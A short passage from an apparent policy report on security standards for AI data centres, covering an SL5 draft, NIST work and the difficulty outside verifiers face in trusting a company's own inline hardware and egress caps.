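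This is a preliminary draft that no company has to follow, although security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed. The US government's work is also at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July, examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in their protection. The agenda of a NIST workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 standard, a standard for a lower security level from the research organisation RAND, and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

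A company that followed the SL5 draft would have inline hardware at its site boundaries and a cap on outgoing data, but it would hold the keys and set the cap itself. A verifier could not rely on the hardware or the cap unless it had its own device on the line or some way to check the company's device.
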